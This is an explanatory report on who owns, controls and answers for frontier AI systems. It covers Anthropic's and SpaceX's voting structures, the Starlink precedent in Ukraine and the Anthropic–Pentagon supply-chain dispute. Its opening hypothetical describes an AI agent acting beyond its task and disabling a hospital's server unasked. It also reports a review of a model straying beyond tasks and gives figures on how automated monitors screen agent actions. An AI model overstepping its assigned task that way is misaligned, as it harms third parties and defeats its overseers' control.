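# Who Answers for a Powerful AI That One Private Owner Holds and a Government Demands

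## What it means to own, control and answer for an AI system

Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given time, and private companies build almost all of them. The three large American developers, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, each released a new flagship model within a ten-day period in November 2026 (TecAdmin, *November 2026 AI Models*, 2026). Governments buy such models for their own work and worry about how others use them, since a model that finds security flaws for a software maker can find the same flaws for a thief. A company may therefore hold legal title to a system that a government wants to use, restrict, share in or own. Most of the law relevant to such disputes is older than AI.

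Suppose a company runs a model that a government's cyber-defence agency says it cannot do without. The agency uses the model as an agent, meaning that it carries out a long task by itself, to find weak points in the government's own networks. The agent follows a connection out of those networks and disables a server that a hospital depends on. No one in the government or at the company asked it to do that. The hospital wants to know who answers for the damage, and several parties were involved. The agency chose the task, the company trained the model and wrote its rules, a founder with most of the votes picked the people who run the company, and a cloud provider owned the machines.

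### Ownership, control and accountability

Ownership is the legal right to use a thing, exclude others from it, sell it and keep the income from it. AI has two layers of ownership. The developer, the company that trains the model and usually also runs it, has rights in the model's files. The owner in the strict sense is whoever has the legal power to direct the developer, such as a founder with a majority of the votes. A small shareholder owns part of the company but lacks that power.

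Control is the practical power to decide what the system does, who may use it and when it stops. A thief who copies a model has control without any right to it. It is more common to have the right but only limited practical control, as figures from Anthropic compiled by the website Globaia illustrate. In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were working at once on the company's most-used internal platform, and over the month they made more than a billion decisions. An automatic monitor checked every action before it ran and blocked about one in 47,000. A second monitor scanned everything afterwards and flagged some 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reached a human reviewer. Anyone controlling agents on that scale does so through general rules, monitors and the ability to halt the whole system, and hardly ever by approving a particular action. Often, no one will have ordered the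 action in question. Some philosophers see a responsibility gap here, meaning a harm for which no human meets the usual conditions for blame.

Accountability covers having to explain a decision, having to pay or be punished for it, and being removable because of it. Someone can easily face one or two of these without the rest. The head of the agency might have to explain the hospital's loss to a legislature and then lose the job, while the hospital collects nothing, because a state can be sued only where it has consented. The company might pay the hospital under a settlement that keeps the facts secret. Its founder might give a full and honest public account, but no shareholder could vote the founder out.

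Even the duty to explain is worth little without access to the evidence. Anthropic let METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, work inside the company from August to October 2026 to find out whether AI was speeding up research there. METR saw internal data and interviewed staff. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Globaia reports that METR concluded the public has to rely on METR's judgement much more than would be ideal.

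### The parts that different people can hold

The AI in a dispute of this kind consists of several separate parts, and a government that obtains one may still lack the others.

The weights are the numbers learned in training that make up the model. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run it without permission, and a developer that has published its weights cannot recall them. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes an offline test of GLM 5.3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, by researchers at Epoch AI, an organisation that measures AI progress. The model built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, with no human input. By contrast, TecAdmin lists all the November flagships as closed, which means customers send requests to the model but never receive a copy of it.

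Taking a model's weights does not give a state the next model, and the current one is soon outdated. In cybersecurity, the best downloadable model scores about as well as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 23 October 2026). If that gap holds, a state that copied today's leading model and did not improve it would, half a year later, have roughly what anyone could download.

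An AI model's code and training data are the recipe for making it. A competent team with the recipe and the necessary computers can rebuild the model, change it or check what went into it. Globaia reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks China could probably steal an American training recipe and then follow within a few months. That forecast implies that the recipe is worth months of lead time, which seems about right for something so easy to copy.

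Developers often lease their computing power. The owner of the machines can switch them off or decline to renew the lease, but owning them gives no say in what the model does while it runs. The machines' location also matters, because a government can send an inspector or a court order to a data centre on its own soil. Bogaart and colleagues estimate that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022, compared with about 10% to China.

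Nobody owns the staff's know-how. Employees can resign, and a state that seized the files but lost the people would have a working model and a poor chance of improving it. That chance depends on how much of the research the models can do themselves. Epoch AI has sorted the work of frontier laboratories into 62 tasks. In its rating, which Globaia reproduces, AI already leads in writing code and launching training runs, while people still choose what to work on, what to release and how to divide the computing power. Anthropic reports that in August 2026 its Claude models led 26% of the work of building their successors, and that no part of this work was fully automated. If that share keeps rising, a state that seizes the weights will have less need of the staff.

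Control also comes from the instructions that shape the model's behaviour. The developer trains some of them in, and the developer or the customer supplies others as text when the model runs. These instructions give people their most direct control over the model's conduct, and they include the usage restrictions (limits on what customers may do with a model) that Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over. Anthropic sells the same underlying model in two forms. TecAdmin describes Claude Mythos 5.2 as Claude Fable 5.2 with fewer cybersecurity and biology safeguards, for organisations that pass the company's checks.

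Writing an AI's instructions does not guarantee that it will follow them, however. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, finds that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what the user wanted, so it often strays beyond the task. This is the kind of fault that would put a hospital's server out of action. The finding is one reviewer's judgement, though he reports that most of the feedback he saw was also negative.

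The last element is the channel through which users reach the model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists ChatGPT Work, the coding tool Codex and the API, the interface through which other companies' software sends requests. Whoever runs a channel can admit, refuse, monitor and cut off customers. OpenAI offers GPT-6 Cyber, its strongest security model, only to approved customers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Companies other than the developer can also own channels. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell Fable 5.2 through their clouds, even though it competes with Google's own models. Each company could stop selling the model at any time but could not change how it behaves.

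The agency in the hospital case had access through such a channel, and it wrote the task. It held none of the other parts.

### Whether any system is dominant

A dominant system is an AI so far ahead of its rivals that a state cannot get the same capability elsewhere. A government that says it "cannot do without" a model may mean only that switching would be slow and annoying. Coming first in a ranking does not show that a system is dominant. The lead has to be large in the work the state needs done, it has to last longer than a switch would take, and the owners of the next-best systems have to be unable to close the gap or unwilling to sell.

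The longest public record of which AI model leads is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 tests into one score per model. OpenAI's GPT-4 ranked first for 352 days, from March 2023 until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. From then until June 2026, Epoch AI counted 17 leading models, which stayed first for a median of about seven weeks and a maximum of 98 days, reached by OpenAI's o1.

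That count is of models, but a government deals with owners. When OpenAI replaces its own leading model with a better one, the lead stays with OpenAI. By Epoch AI's dates for record-setting models, OpenAI held first place from September 2024 to November 2025, except for two or three weeks in spring 2025 when Google DeepMind held it. The seven-week figure therefore overstates how often the lead changed owners. In a newer count by Globaia, based on Epoch's data, the record passed between laboratories 12 times from GPT-4's release to November 2026, or about once every three to four months.

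Both counts treat any rise in the score as a change of leader, but Epoch AI notes that some of the differences are within the margin of error. Developers can also tune their models to the tests, which Epoch AI acknowledges may make some models look more capable than they are.

In the latest change, on 9 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, five points above the previous high, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Bogaart and colleagues call the jump notable but add that it is a single data point. The frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, so five points equal a little over four months of progress at the usual rate. Eight days later OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, and Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, treats the two models as the top pair on the index. Neither met Epoch's standard for an employee when she tried them on Epoch's own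 work.

Other yardsticks do not even agree on the leader:

- On a second composite index, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts Fable 5.2 first, GPT-6.2 Astra second and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon third. Fable's lead exists only at its most expensive setting, and one notch lower thezvi finds a tie.
- On Arena, where users vote on answers without knowing which model wrote them, Gemini 4 Carbon came first and Fable 5.2 seventh in the week of 16 to 22 November, according to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese news site's weekly ranking.
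- On GDPx, a set of professional tasks from chip design to law, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, have GPT-6.2 Astra in front.

Models' strengths also differ by field. Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the earlier Astra was ahead of all others in mathematics but behind Anthropic's Fable 5.1 in programming.

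On this evidence no company has a dominant system, at least for the American government, which has three domestic suppliers within a few months of one another. Foreign governments are in a different position. Epoch AI found in January 2026 that every model at the frontier since 2023 had come from the United States, and that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. A European ministry can choose among Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but all three answer to the American government. Public rankings also cover only models that outsiders can test, so a company could be further ahead with one that it has not released.

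### If one system pulls clear

Some evidence suggests that the close race may not last. METR concluded in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. After adding that result to their own model, all six forecasters at the AI Futures Project now expect that in 2027 an AI will be able to do all of an AI company's coding and match the research judgement of its best people. A leader's margin would keep growing only if each gain sped up the next. As Globaia points out, a one-time jump would fit the same data equally well, and all the evidence rests on one evaluator's view of one company.

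If only one company could supply such a system, the bargaining would change first. When several suppliers are nearly equal, an owner who refuses a government's terms loses a customer, and the government loses some time. If there were only one, its refusal would be close to a veto over public policy. Barring the company from public contracts would hurt the agencies at least as much as the company, so the government's mildest form of pressure would stop working and harsher measures would start to seem reasonable to it.

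The owner would also be harder to hold accountable. A heavy fine is a weak threat against a firm that the state needs to keep running. Customers who dislike how the owner behaves could no longer leave. Removing the person in charge would then depend entirely on whether somebody has the legal power to do it, and where a founder holds most of the votes, it is possible that nobody inside the company has that power.

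The mildest means of controlling an AI system are the owner's votes, contracts and terms of use. A government can go further by excluding the supplier from public contracts or issuing compulsory orders under existing statutes. Congress can pass an Act that binds the company or halts the system. More drastically, the state can take shares in the company, with or without seats on the board. The most drastic measure is full nationalisation, which transfers the company or its essential assets to the state.

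## How a private owner decides what the system does, and who can overrule the owner

Suppose the founder in the hospital case wants the company's agents to refuse fewer security tasks. The founder's votes elect the directors, who appoint and can dismiss the chief executive. The chief executive approves a written description of how the model should behave, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude or OpenAI's Model Spec. Researchers then train the model on it by writing examples, having people or other models grade the answers, and adjusting the weights until the model usually behaves as approved. Other staff write the usage restrictions and decide which customers get a version with fewer safeguards. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes the same chain at Anthropic and notes that the people at the top do not approve individual refusals.

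Shareholders usually elect directors once a year and training takes weeks, but changes to the text instructions supplied when the model runs take effect at once. Anyone who can edit those instructions can change the product for every user before a director hears about it. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions.

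Staff can slow a decision by objecting or resigning. In principle, the model can also resist. In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic instructs Claude to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. But a company can remove such a refusal by retraining the model.

### Founders with a majority of the votes

A founder who is also chairman and chief executive leads both the board and the management. Musk has all these roles at SpaceX, which acquired xAI in February 2026. SpaceX's Class A shares, which are sold to the public, carry one vote each, and its Class B shares carry ten. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) put Musk's share of the votes at 85.1% in May 2026. He held 12.3% of the Class A shares and 93.6% of the Class B shares, according to investingLive (2026).

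In June SpaceX sold shares to the public for the first time. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed that month, leaves blank the percentage of the vote Musk would hold afterwards. According to figures in The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), SpaceX initially raised $75 billion at a valuation of about $1.77 trillion. That is about 4% of the company, in shares with one vote each, so the sale by itself would have reduced Musk's share of the vote by only about one percentage point.

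Class B holders elect a majority of SpaceX's board, and Musk can elect the remaining directors as long as he has most of the combined votes. Only Class B holders can vote to remove him as chief executive, chairman or director. Fortune (2026) describes a letter in which overseers of investment funds complained that he could therefore lose his job only by voting against himself.

Mark Zuckerberg has a smaller majority at Meta, with 61% of the votes from roughly 13% of the shares, according to a shareholder resolution in PRI's *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*. In Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), the board opposed a resolution against the two-class share structure, arguing that the structure lets managers focus on the long term. The resolution got 26.5% of the vote, according to corpgov's *Meta AGM Results*. If Zuckerberg voted all his shares against it, at least two-thirds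 of the other votes were in favour. Shareholders also proposed that Meta publish results separately for each class, which would make that split official, but the board opposed the proposal and it failed.

### A trust and a foundation

Anthropic divides power between its seven co-founders and an independent trust. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes five classes of stock, two of which have only one share each. The founders hold one of these, the Class F share, through a company called Founder LLC. It carries 50.1% of the vote on most shareholder matters, no matter how many new shares Anthropic issues. Each founder has one vote on how to use it, so any four can decide. If they cannot form a majority, the Class F votes are split in the same proportions as the public's votes.

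The founders did not have this majority before Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, Founder LLC held no shares until the offering, and each founder owned 3.6% or 3.7% of the Class A stock, about a quarter in total. Since the offering, each also has 1.6% of the total vote through ordinary shares. Voting together, the seven have about 61%, the same as Zuckerberg has at Meta, but no single founder can use that majority alone. The offering raised $81.3 billion from the public and turned the founders' large minority into a majority that new share issues cannot dilute.

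The other special share, Class T, belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Its trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they elect four of the seven directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original design, in which the trust elected one of five directors at first and was to elect three eventually. The trust's chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The other trustees are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The trust's fifth seat was empty in October 2026.

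The trust cannot directly dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. It can only elect and remove directors, who would then have to dismiss him themselves, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* It also has no authority over strategy or daily management. The trust may be weaker than its four board seats suggest. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi reads the company's filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule it. Employees have their own class of shares, which carries votes on a few special matters. There is no public record of the trust using its majority against the founders, so it is hard to know how such a conflict would end.

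The trust has also made it easier for a founder to influence the board. Because the trust elects most of the directors, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules and does not need an independent committee to nominate directors. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic used this exemption to put its president Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister, on its nominating committee.

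Anthropic's founders will eventually have to give up their majority. If fewer than three of them remain in Founder LLC for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which their special share disappears. The trust's share has no expiry date. Unlike the founders' majority, Musk's and Zuckerberg's depend on shares they own personally.

Since a reorganisation in October 2025, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation has been able to appoint every director of OpenAI and replace them at any time. The Foundation owned about 26% of the company at that point and Microsoft about 27%, though later investment has probably diluted both stakes. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the reorganisation only with conditions. A safety committee of the Foundation can halt a model's release, and on safety questions the directors must put the company's mission before shareholders' profits.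 The conditions give the two attorneys general, both elected officials, a form of control over OpenAI that has no counterpart at SpaceX or Meta.

Legal power to appoint and dismiss may still not be enough. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's non-profit dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff, including the people who knew how to build the models, supported him and threatened to leave for Microsoft. Within five days Altman was back and most of the directors who had voted him out were gone. Anthropic's trustees would have to expect something similar if they moved against the founders.

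### Choosing who gets the strongest cyber tools

An owner's decisions affect the public most directly when the company chooses its customers. In April 2026 Anthropic kept the first Claude Mythos model off general sale because of its skill at finding security flaws. It gave access to a group it chose, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, so that they could repair their own software and software that others depend on. Anthropic still restricts the Mythos line, and OpenAI also restricts GPT-6 Cyber while selling GPT-6 Astra widely.

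There is a good case for letting the developer choose who gets access to such a model. Releasing it to everyone would help thieves as much as defenders, and the developer knows better than anyone what the model can do. Downloadable models currently lag closed ones by about half a year, so restricting access also gives approved customers that long to fix their systems before anyone can download a comparable tool. But a hospital or small bank without access may spend those months with flaws that larger institutions have already found and fixed.

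An applicant that Anthropic or OpenAI rejects can ask the company to reconsider, but cannot appeal to any public body. American law generally lets a business choose its customers, a principle the Supreme Court stated in *United States v. Colgate* in 1919. Competition and discrimination law make exceptions, but these would rarely cover exclusion from a security programme. No federal agency licenses frontier models, so none reviews the companies' lists. The companies could offer a right of appeal by publishing their criteria and letting an outside panel hear complaints, while still turning away anyone who might misuse the model.

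Governments are customers too, and refusing them is riskier: the Pentagon treated Anthropic's usage restrictions as grounds for excluding the company.

### Starlink in Ukraine

The closest precedent for one person controlling a system that a state depended on also involves Musk. Two days after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, asked Musk on Twitter for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, and within hours Musk replied that it was active. Ukrainian forces came to rely on it to fly drones, direct artillery and communicate. SpaceX, the American and Polish governments and private donors shared the cost. No known contract obliged SpaceX to provide coverage wherever the Ukrainian army was fighting.

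In September 2022 Ukraine sent explosive sea drones towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea. Elon Musk said that Ukraine had made an emergency request to extend Starlink coverage to Sevastopol, and that he refused because he did not want SpaceX to be complicit in a major escalation of the war. He also cited American sanctions on Crimea, and said he would have turned the service on if the president had ordered it. Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023) had reported that Musk ordered engineers to switch off coverage near the Crimean coast and that the drones lost their connection. After Musk disputed this, Isaacson accepted that the restriction had already been in place.

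Reuters made a more serious allegation in July 2025. Citing three people familiar with the order, it reported that Musk had ordered a shutdown in late September 2022 in areas that included part of the Kherson region, where Ukraine was counterattacking. Troops lost contact, drones went dark, and an attempt to surround a Russian position at the town of Beryslav stalled. SpaceX called the report inaccurate without saying what was wrong with it. If Reuters is right, Musk took away a service that soldiers were using in battle, which is much graver than declining to extend it. Even if Reuters is wrong, the Crimean refusal, which he admits, shows that a private citizen could decide how far an army's communications reached.

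Cost also became a source of pressure that autumn. In October 2022, CNN reported that SpaceX had asked the Pentagon to take over the bill, which SpaceX estimated at nearly $400 million for the following year. Musk withdrew the request after the report caused an outcry. In June 2023, the Pentagon confirmed that it had bought Starlink service for Ukraine but did not disclose the price or terms. Washington now had a contract to enforce, but Ukraine still depended on an agreement between an American company and the American government.

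Musk chose when to explain himself, and did so in posts and interviews, mostly a year after the event. Senator Elizabeth Warren called for an investigation, and Jack Reed, chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, said the committee was looking into the matter. No court or regulator is known to have penalised Musk or SpaceX over either episode, and SpaceX's shareholders could not have removed him.

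No AI model is yet as dominant as Starlink was in Ukraine, which had no other network of the same quality. A dominant AI would give its owner less visible control than Starlink's owner had. Soldiers notice at once when a connection fails, but an agency might take months to notice that its model had begun giving slightly worse help with certain tasks.

### Where the checks on an owner run out

Directors owe duties to the company and its shareholders, and courts rarely second-guess a decision by directors who informed themselves and had no personal interest in it. Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of people the company affects, and its stated public purpose. This duty protects directors who give up profit for safety, but it also gives them a defence for almost any decision, because the law does not rank the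 three.

The people affected cannot sue to enforce that balance. Delaware reserves such suits for shareholders with at least 2% of the company or, if it is listed on a stock exchange, the lesser of 2% and $2 million in shares. For Anthropic, 2% would be about $22 billion at the offer price. Going public lowered the threshold to $2 million, which let many more investors bring such a suit, even as it confirmed the founders' control. The hospital still could not bring one, though it might claim compensation for the harm itself.

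Shareholders have a harder time suing at SpaceX, a Texas corporation. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk will be king at SpaceX* reports that SpaceX's bylaws send most lawsuits to a new Texas business court or to mandatory arbitration. Lipton, an expert interviewed for the article, expects that in most cases no one will sue.

Even a large payment may have little effect on the person in charge. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that in August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, after years of resisting shareholders who had raised the issue. Zuckerberg owns roughly 13% of the shares, so he bears about 13% of that cost, and he remains chief executive.

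Securities law requires companies that sell shares to the public to disclose their risks. Anthropic's disclosure ran to about 94 pages, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. The company warned that its models might take harmful actions on their own and that a catastrophe could cause more damage than it could insure. Such warnings inform investors and may help the company if investors later sue, but they give nobody the power to make the product safer. An opinion article in Common Dreams points out that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American market regulator, can delay an offering but cannot block it on the grounds that the business is dangerous.

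Outside evaluators working inside a company can learn far more than investors do, but they cannot order it to stop. Anthropic has committed to having such evaluators, though it can still limit what they publish, as it did with METR. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that, on the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident its systems were safe, and would not yield to business or political pressure. But thezvi interprets its filing to mean that Anthropic will not slow down unless the whole industry does, and that it expects to lose to its rivals unless AI increasingly builds its own successors. Anthropic has also committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and related infrastructure, which would make a long pause very expensive. Under these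 conditions, Amodei's promise would be more reliable if someone outside the company could enforce it.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 did not provide such a person. The heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump. It mainly concerns voluntary measures, including internal and external auditors to assess safety, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). A company that ignored it would face embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger, but no legal penalty. An external auditor also has less reason to be blunt when the company can replace it.

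Illinois goes further with SB 315, a state law that requires audits from 2028. A company can't drop a legal duty as easily as a promise. But an audit can only expose a bad decision, and at a company where the founder holds a majority, reversing that decision usually means persuading the founder. By 2028 the models will also be several generations beyond today's. Congress might cancel the duty before it takes effect, since AP reports that lawmakers have not agreed whether federal AI rules should override state rules.

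## When the owner refuses the government's terms: Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, declared Anthropic a risk to national security after the company refused to let the military use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The declaration went further than switching to another supplier, which a government can do when it dislikes a company's terms. A federal court in California has since struck down one form of the declaration, while a federal appeals court in Washington has upheld another.

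### From a $200 million agreement to a blacklist

American defence and intelligence agencies started using Claude in 2024, and the Pentagon got a dedicated version, Claude Gov, in March 2025. Its usage restrictions were looser than those for ordinary customers. The military could use it for offensive cyber operations and to analyse foreign intelligence, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or "lethal autonomous warfare". At the time, the Pentagon did not treat these two bans as a security problem. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts this history, most of it undisputed, in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Three other American AI companies also signed contracts of the same size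 in July 2025, according to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*.

That autumn the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on its GenAI.mil platform. It told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and accept "all lawful uses", a term that makes the law the only limit on what the customer does. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services, so Anthropic was now asking for an exception to a general rule.

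Dario Amodei negotiated for Anthropic with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Michael says that in December Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get permission for an exception to either ban. Anthropic was offering some flexibility, but Michael took the offer as a demand for a role in approving operations. In January American forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that the dispute came to a head after Anthropic raised concerns about Claude's use in an overseas operation, which media reports identified as the capture. The evidence before Lin showed only that an unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a remark to a software supplier. It did not show what the executive was worried about.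 Amodei later told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection.

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept "all lawful uses". If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the bans. Amodei refused publicly on the 26th. On the afternoon of the 27th President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, allowing six months for those that depended on it. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

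Michael dated his four-page risk memo Monday 2 March, one business day after the announcement, and Hegseth signed the formal determination the next day. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract: "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received its official notice the same day. On 5 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

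### What each side was defending

The Pentagon holds that elected leaders and the officials they appoint decide how the country fights, within laws passed by Congress, and that a supplier's bans add a second set of limits that no voter chose. The bans also create doubt during an operation, when an officer cannot stop to ask a company what it meant by "autonomous". Hegseth told Amodei that other suppliers had never asked for a veto. Joel Thayer, a lawyer at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, put the argument most carefully in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but not that it may embed itself in military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

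Anthropic agrees that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and Amodei said the company had never objected to a particular operation. But it argues that it knows what its own product can do. It concluded from its tests that Claude was not reliable enough to take part in killing without human control, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, it argues that AI allows kinds of monitoring that lawmakers did not foresee, so a promise to follow existing law protects Americans less than it seems to. If the Pentagon disagreed, it could use another supplier, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help with the switch.

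Thayer and Anthropic therefore agree that a company may decline the work and that the Pentagon may go elsewhere. The lawsuits concern what else the government may do to a company that declines.

### Two laws for excluding risky suppliers

Hegseth relied on two statutes, which differ in what triggers them, how much warning a company gets and which court hears a challenge.

Congress passed the older law, now section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code, because it feared that a global electronics industry would give enemies a way into military networks. Only the Pentagon can use it. It applies when there is a risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. Such systems include those used for intelligence, commanding forces and operating weapons. The secretary must consult procurement officials and then find in writing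 that exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. He must also tell committees of Congress what other measures he considered and why he rejected them. The Pentagon's own regulations require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. The statute does not require any warning to the company, which makes sense if the target is a foreign spy agency. The exclusion covers national security systems and the technology that goes into them. A company can challenge it in an ordinary federal trial court under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law that lets judges set aside unlawful or unreasoned agency decisions.

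The newer power comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, in section 4713 of Title 41. Any agency head can use it, and it covers information technology generally. It applies when there is a risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the product to deny, disrupt or manipulate its use. The agency head must make the same two findings, on necessity and on less intrusive measures. Normally the agency must first notify the company and give it 30 days to respond. If the agency head finds, as Hegseth did, that an urgent national security interest requires it, the agency can exclude the company at once and hear its objections afterwards. A challenge under the 2018 Act goes to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, without a trial.

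Anthropic went to both courts on 9 March.

### The California ruling

The California case covered Trump's order, Hegseth's announcement and the section 3252 designation. Lin blocked all three on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August.

Her central finding was that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech. Anthropic had to show that its public statements were a substantial reason for the punishment. The government then had to show that it would have acted the same way without them. Much of the evidence came from the government's own documents. Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown from a "potentially manageable" matter to an "unacceptable" threat during the negotiations, partly because Anthropic had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Trump and Hegseth attacked the company's ideology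 in the posts announcing the penalties. The private negotiations had stayed polite, and the two bans had been in force for two years without complaint.

The government replied that it would have seen the same danger if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin rejected this, in part because government lawyers had also said that the Pentagon feared secret changes to Claude whatever its contract allowed. She inferred that accepting the terms would not have protected Anthropic. This inference is one of the weaker steps in her reasoning, because the refusal itself could have caused the fear. Her finding does not depend on it, since Michael's memo lists the press campaign as a reason.

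Lin also examined whether the danger was real. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot do this. Once Anthropic has delivered a model for the Pentagon's systems, it cannot alter the model, switch it off or see what users ask it. A new version must replace the old one completely, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each version before approving it. The government then dropped the claim about interference during an operation and argued instead that Anthropic might hide something in a future version. At the hearing in July, Fortune reports, Justice Department lawyers called AI models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them. If that is true, it applies to every supplier's models, and the government conceded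 that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other company's.

This left only distrust of Anthropic as a reason, and Lin held that section 3252 requires more. It concerns covert acts by an adversary, she wrote, and Anthropic had stated its limits openly. She also found serious faults in the procedure:

- Anthropic had no chance to respond before the government blacklisted it. It could easily have corrected Michael's mistake about its access to delivered models.
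- Hegseth asserted that no less intrusive measure would work, but the Pentagon produced no sign that anyone had considered one.
- Michael wrote the risk assessment while he was negotiating with the company. The regulations gave that job to the under secretary for intelligence.
- The government's lawyers conceded that no law allowed Hegseth to ban military contractors from all business with Anthropic.

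Finally, Lin did not believe that the officials believed their own warnings. Hegseth had threatened to force Anthropic to supply the government shortly before he called the company a danger. The day after the designation, Michael had said a deal was close. By April, according to news reports in evidence, the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, was deploying Anthropic's Mythos model.

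Lin ruled for the government on one point, finding that Anthropic had not proved that Trump lacked any constitutional or statutory power to order agencies to stop using its products. She also left the Pentagon free to end its dealings with Anthropic by lawful means.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The Washington case, *Anthropic PBC v. Department of War*, No. 26-1049, concerned only the exclusion under the 2018 Act. On 8 April the three judges refused to suspend the exclusion while they considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes them weighing "financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing the military's supply of AI during an active conflict. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic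 Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

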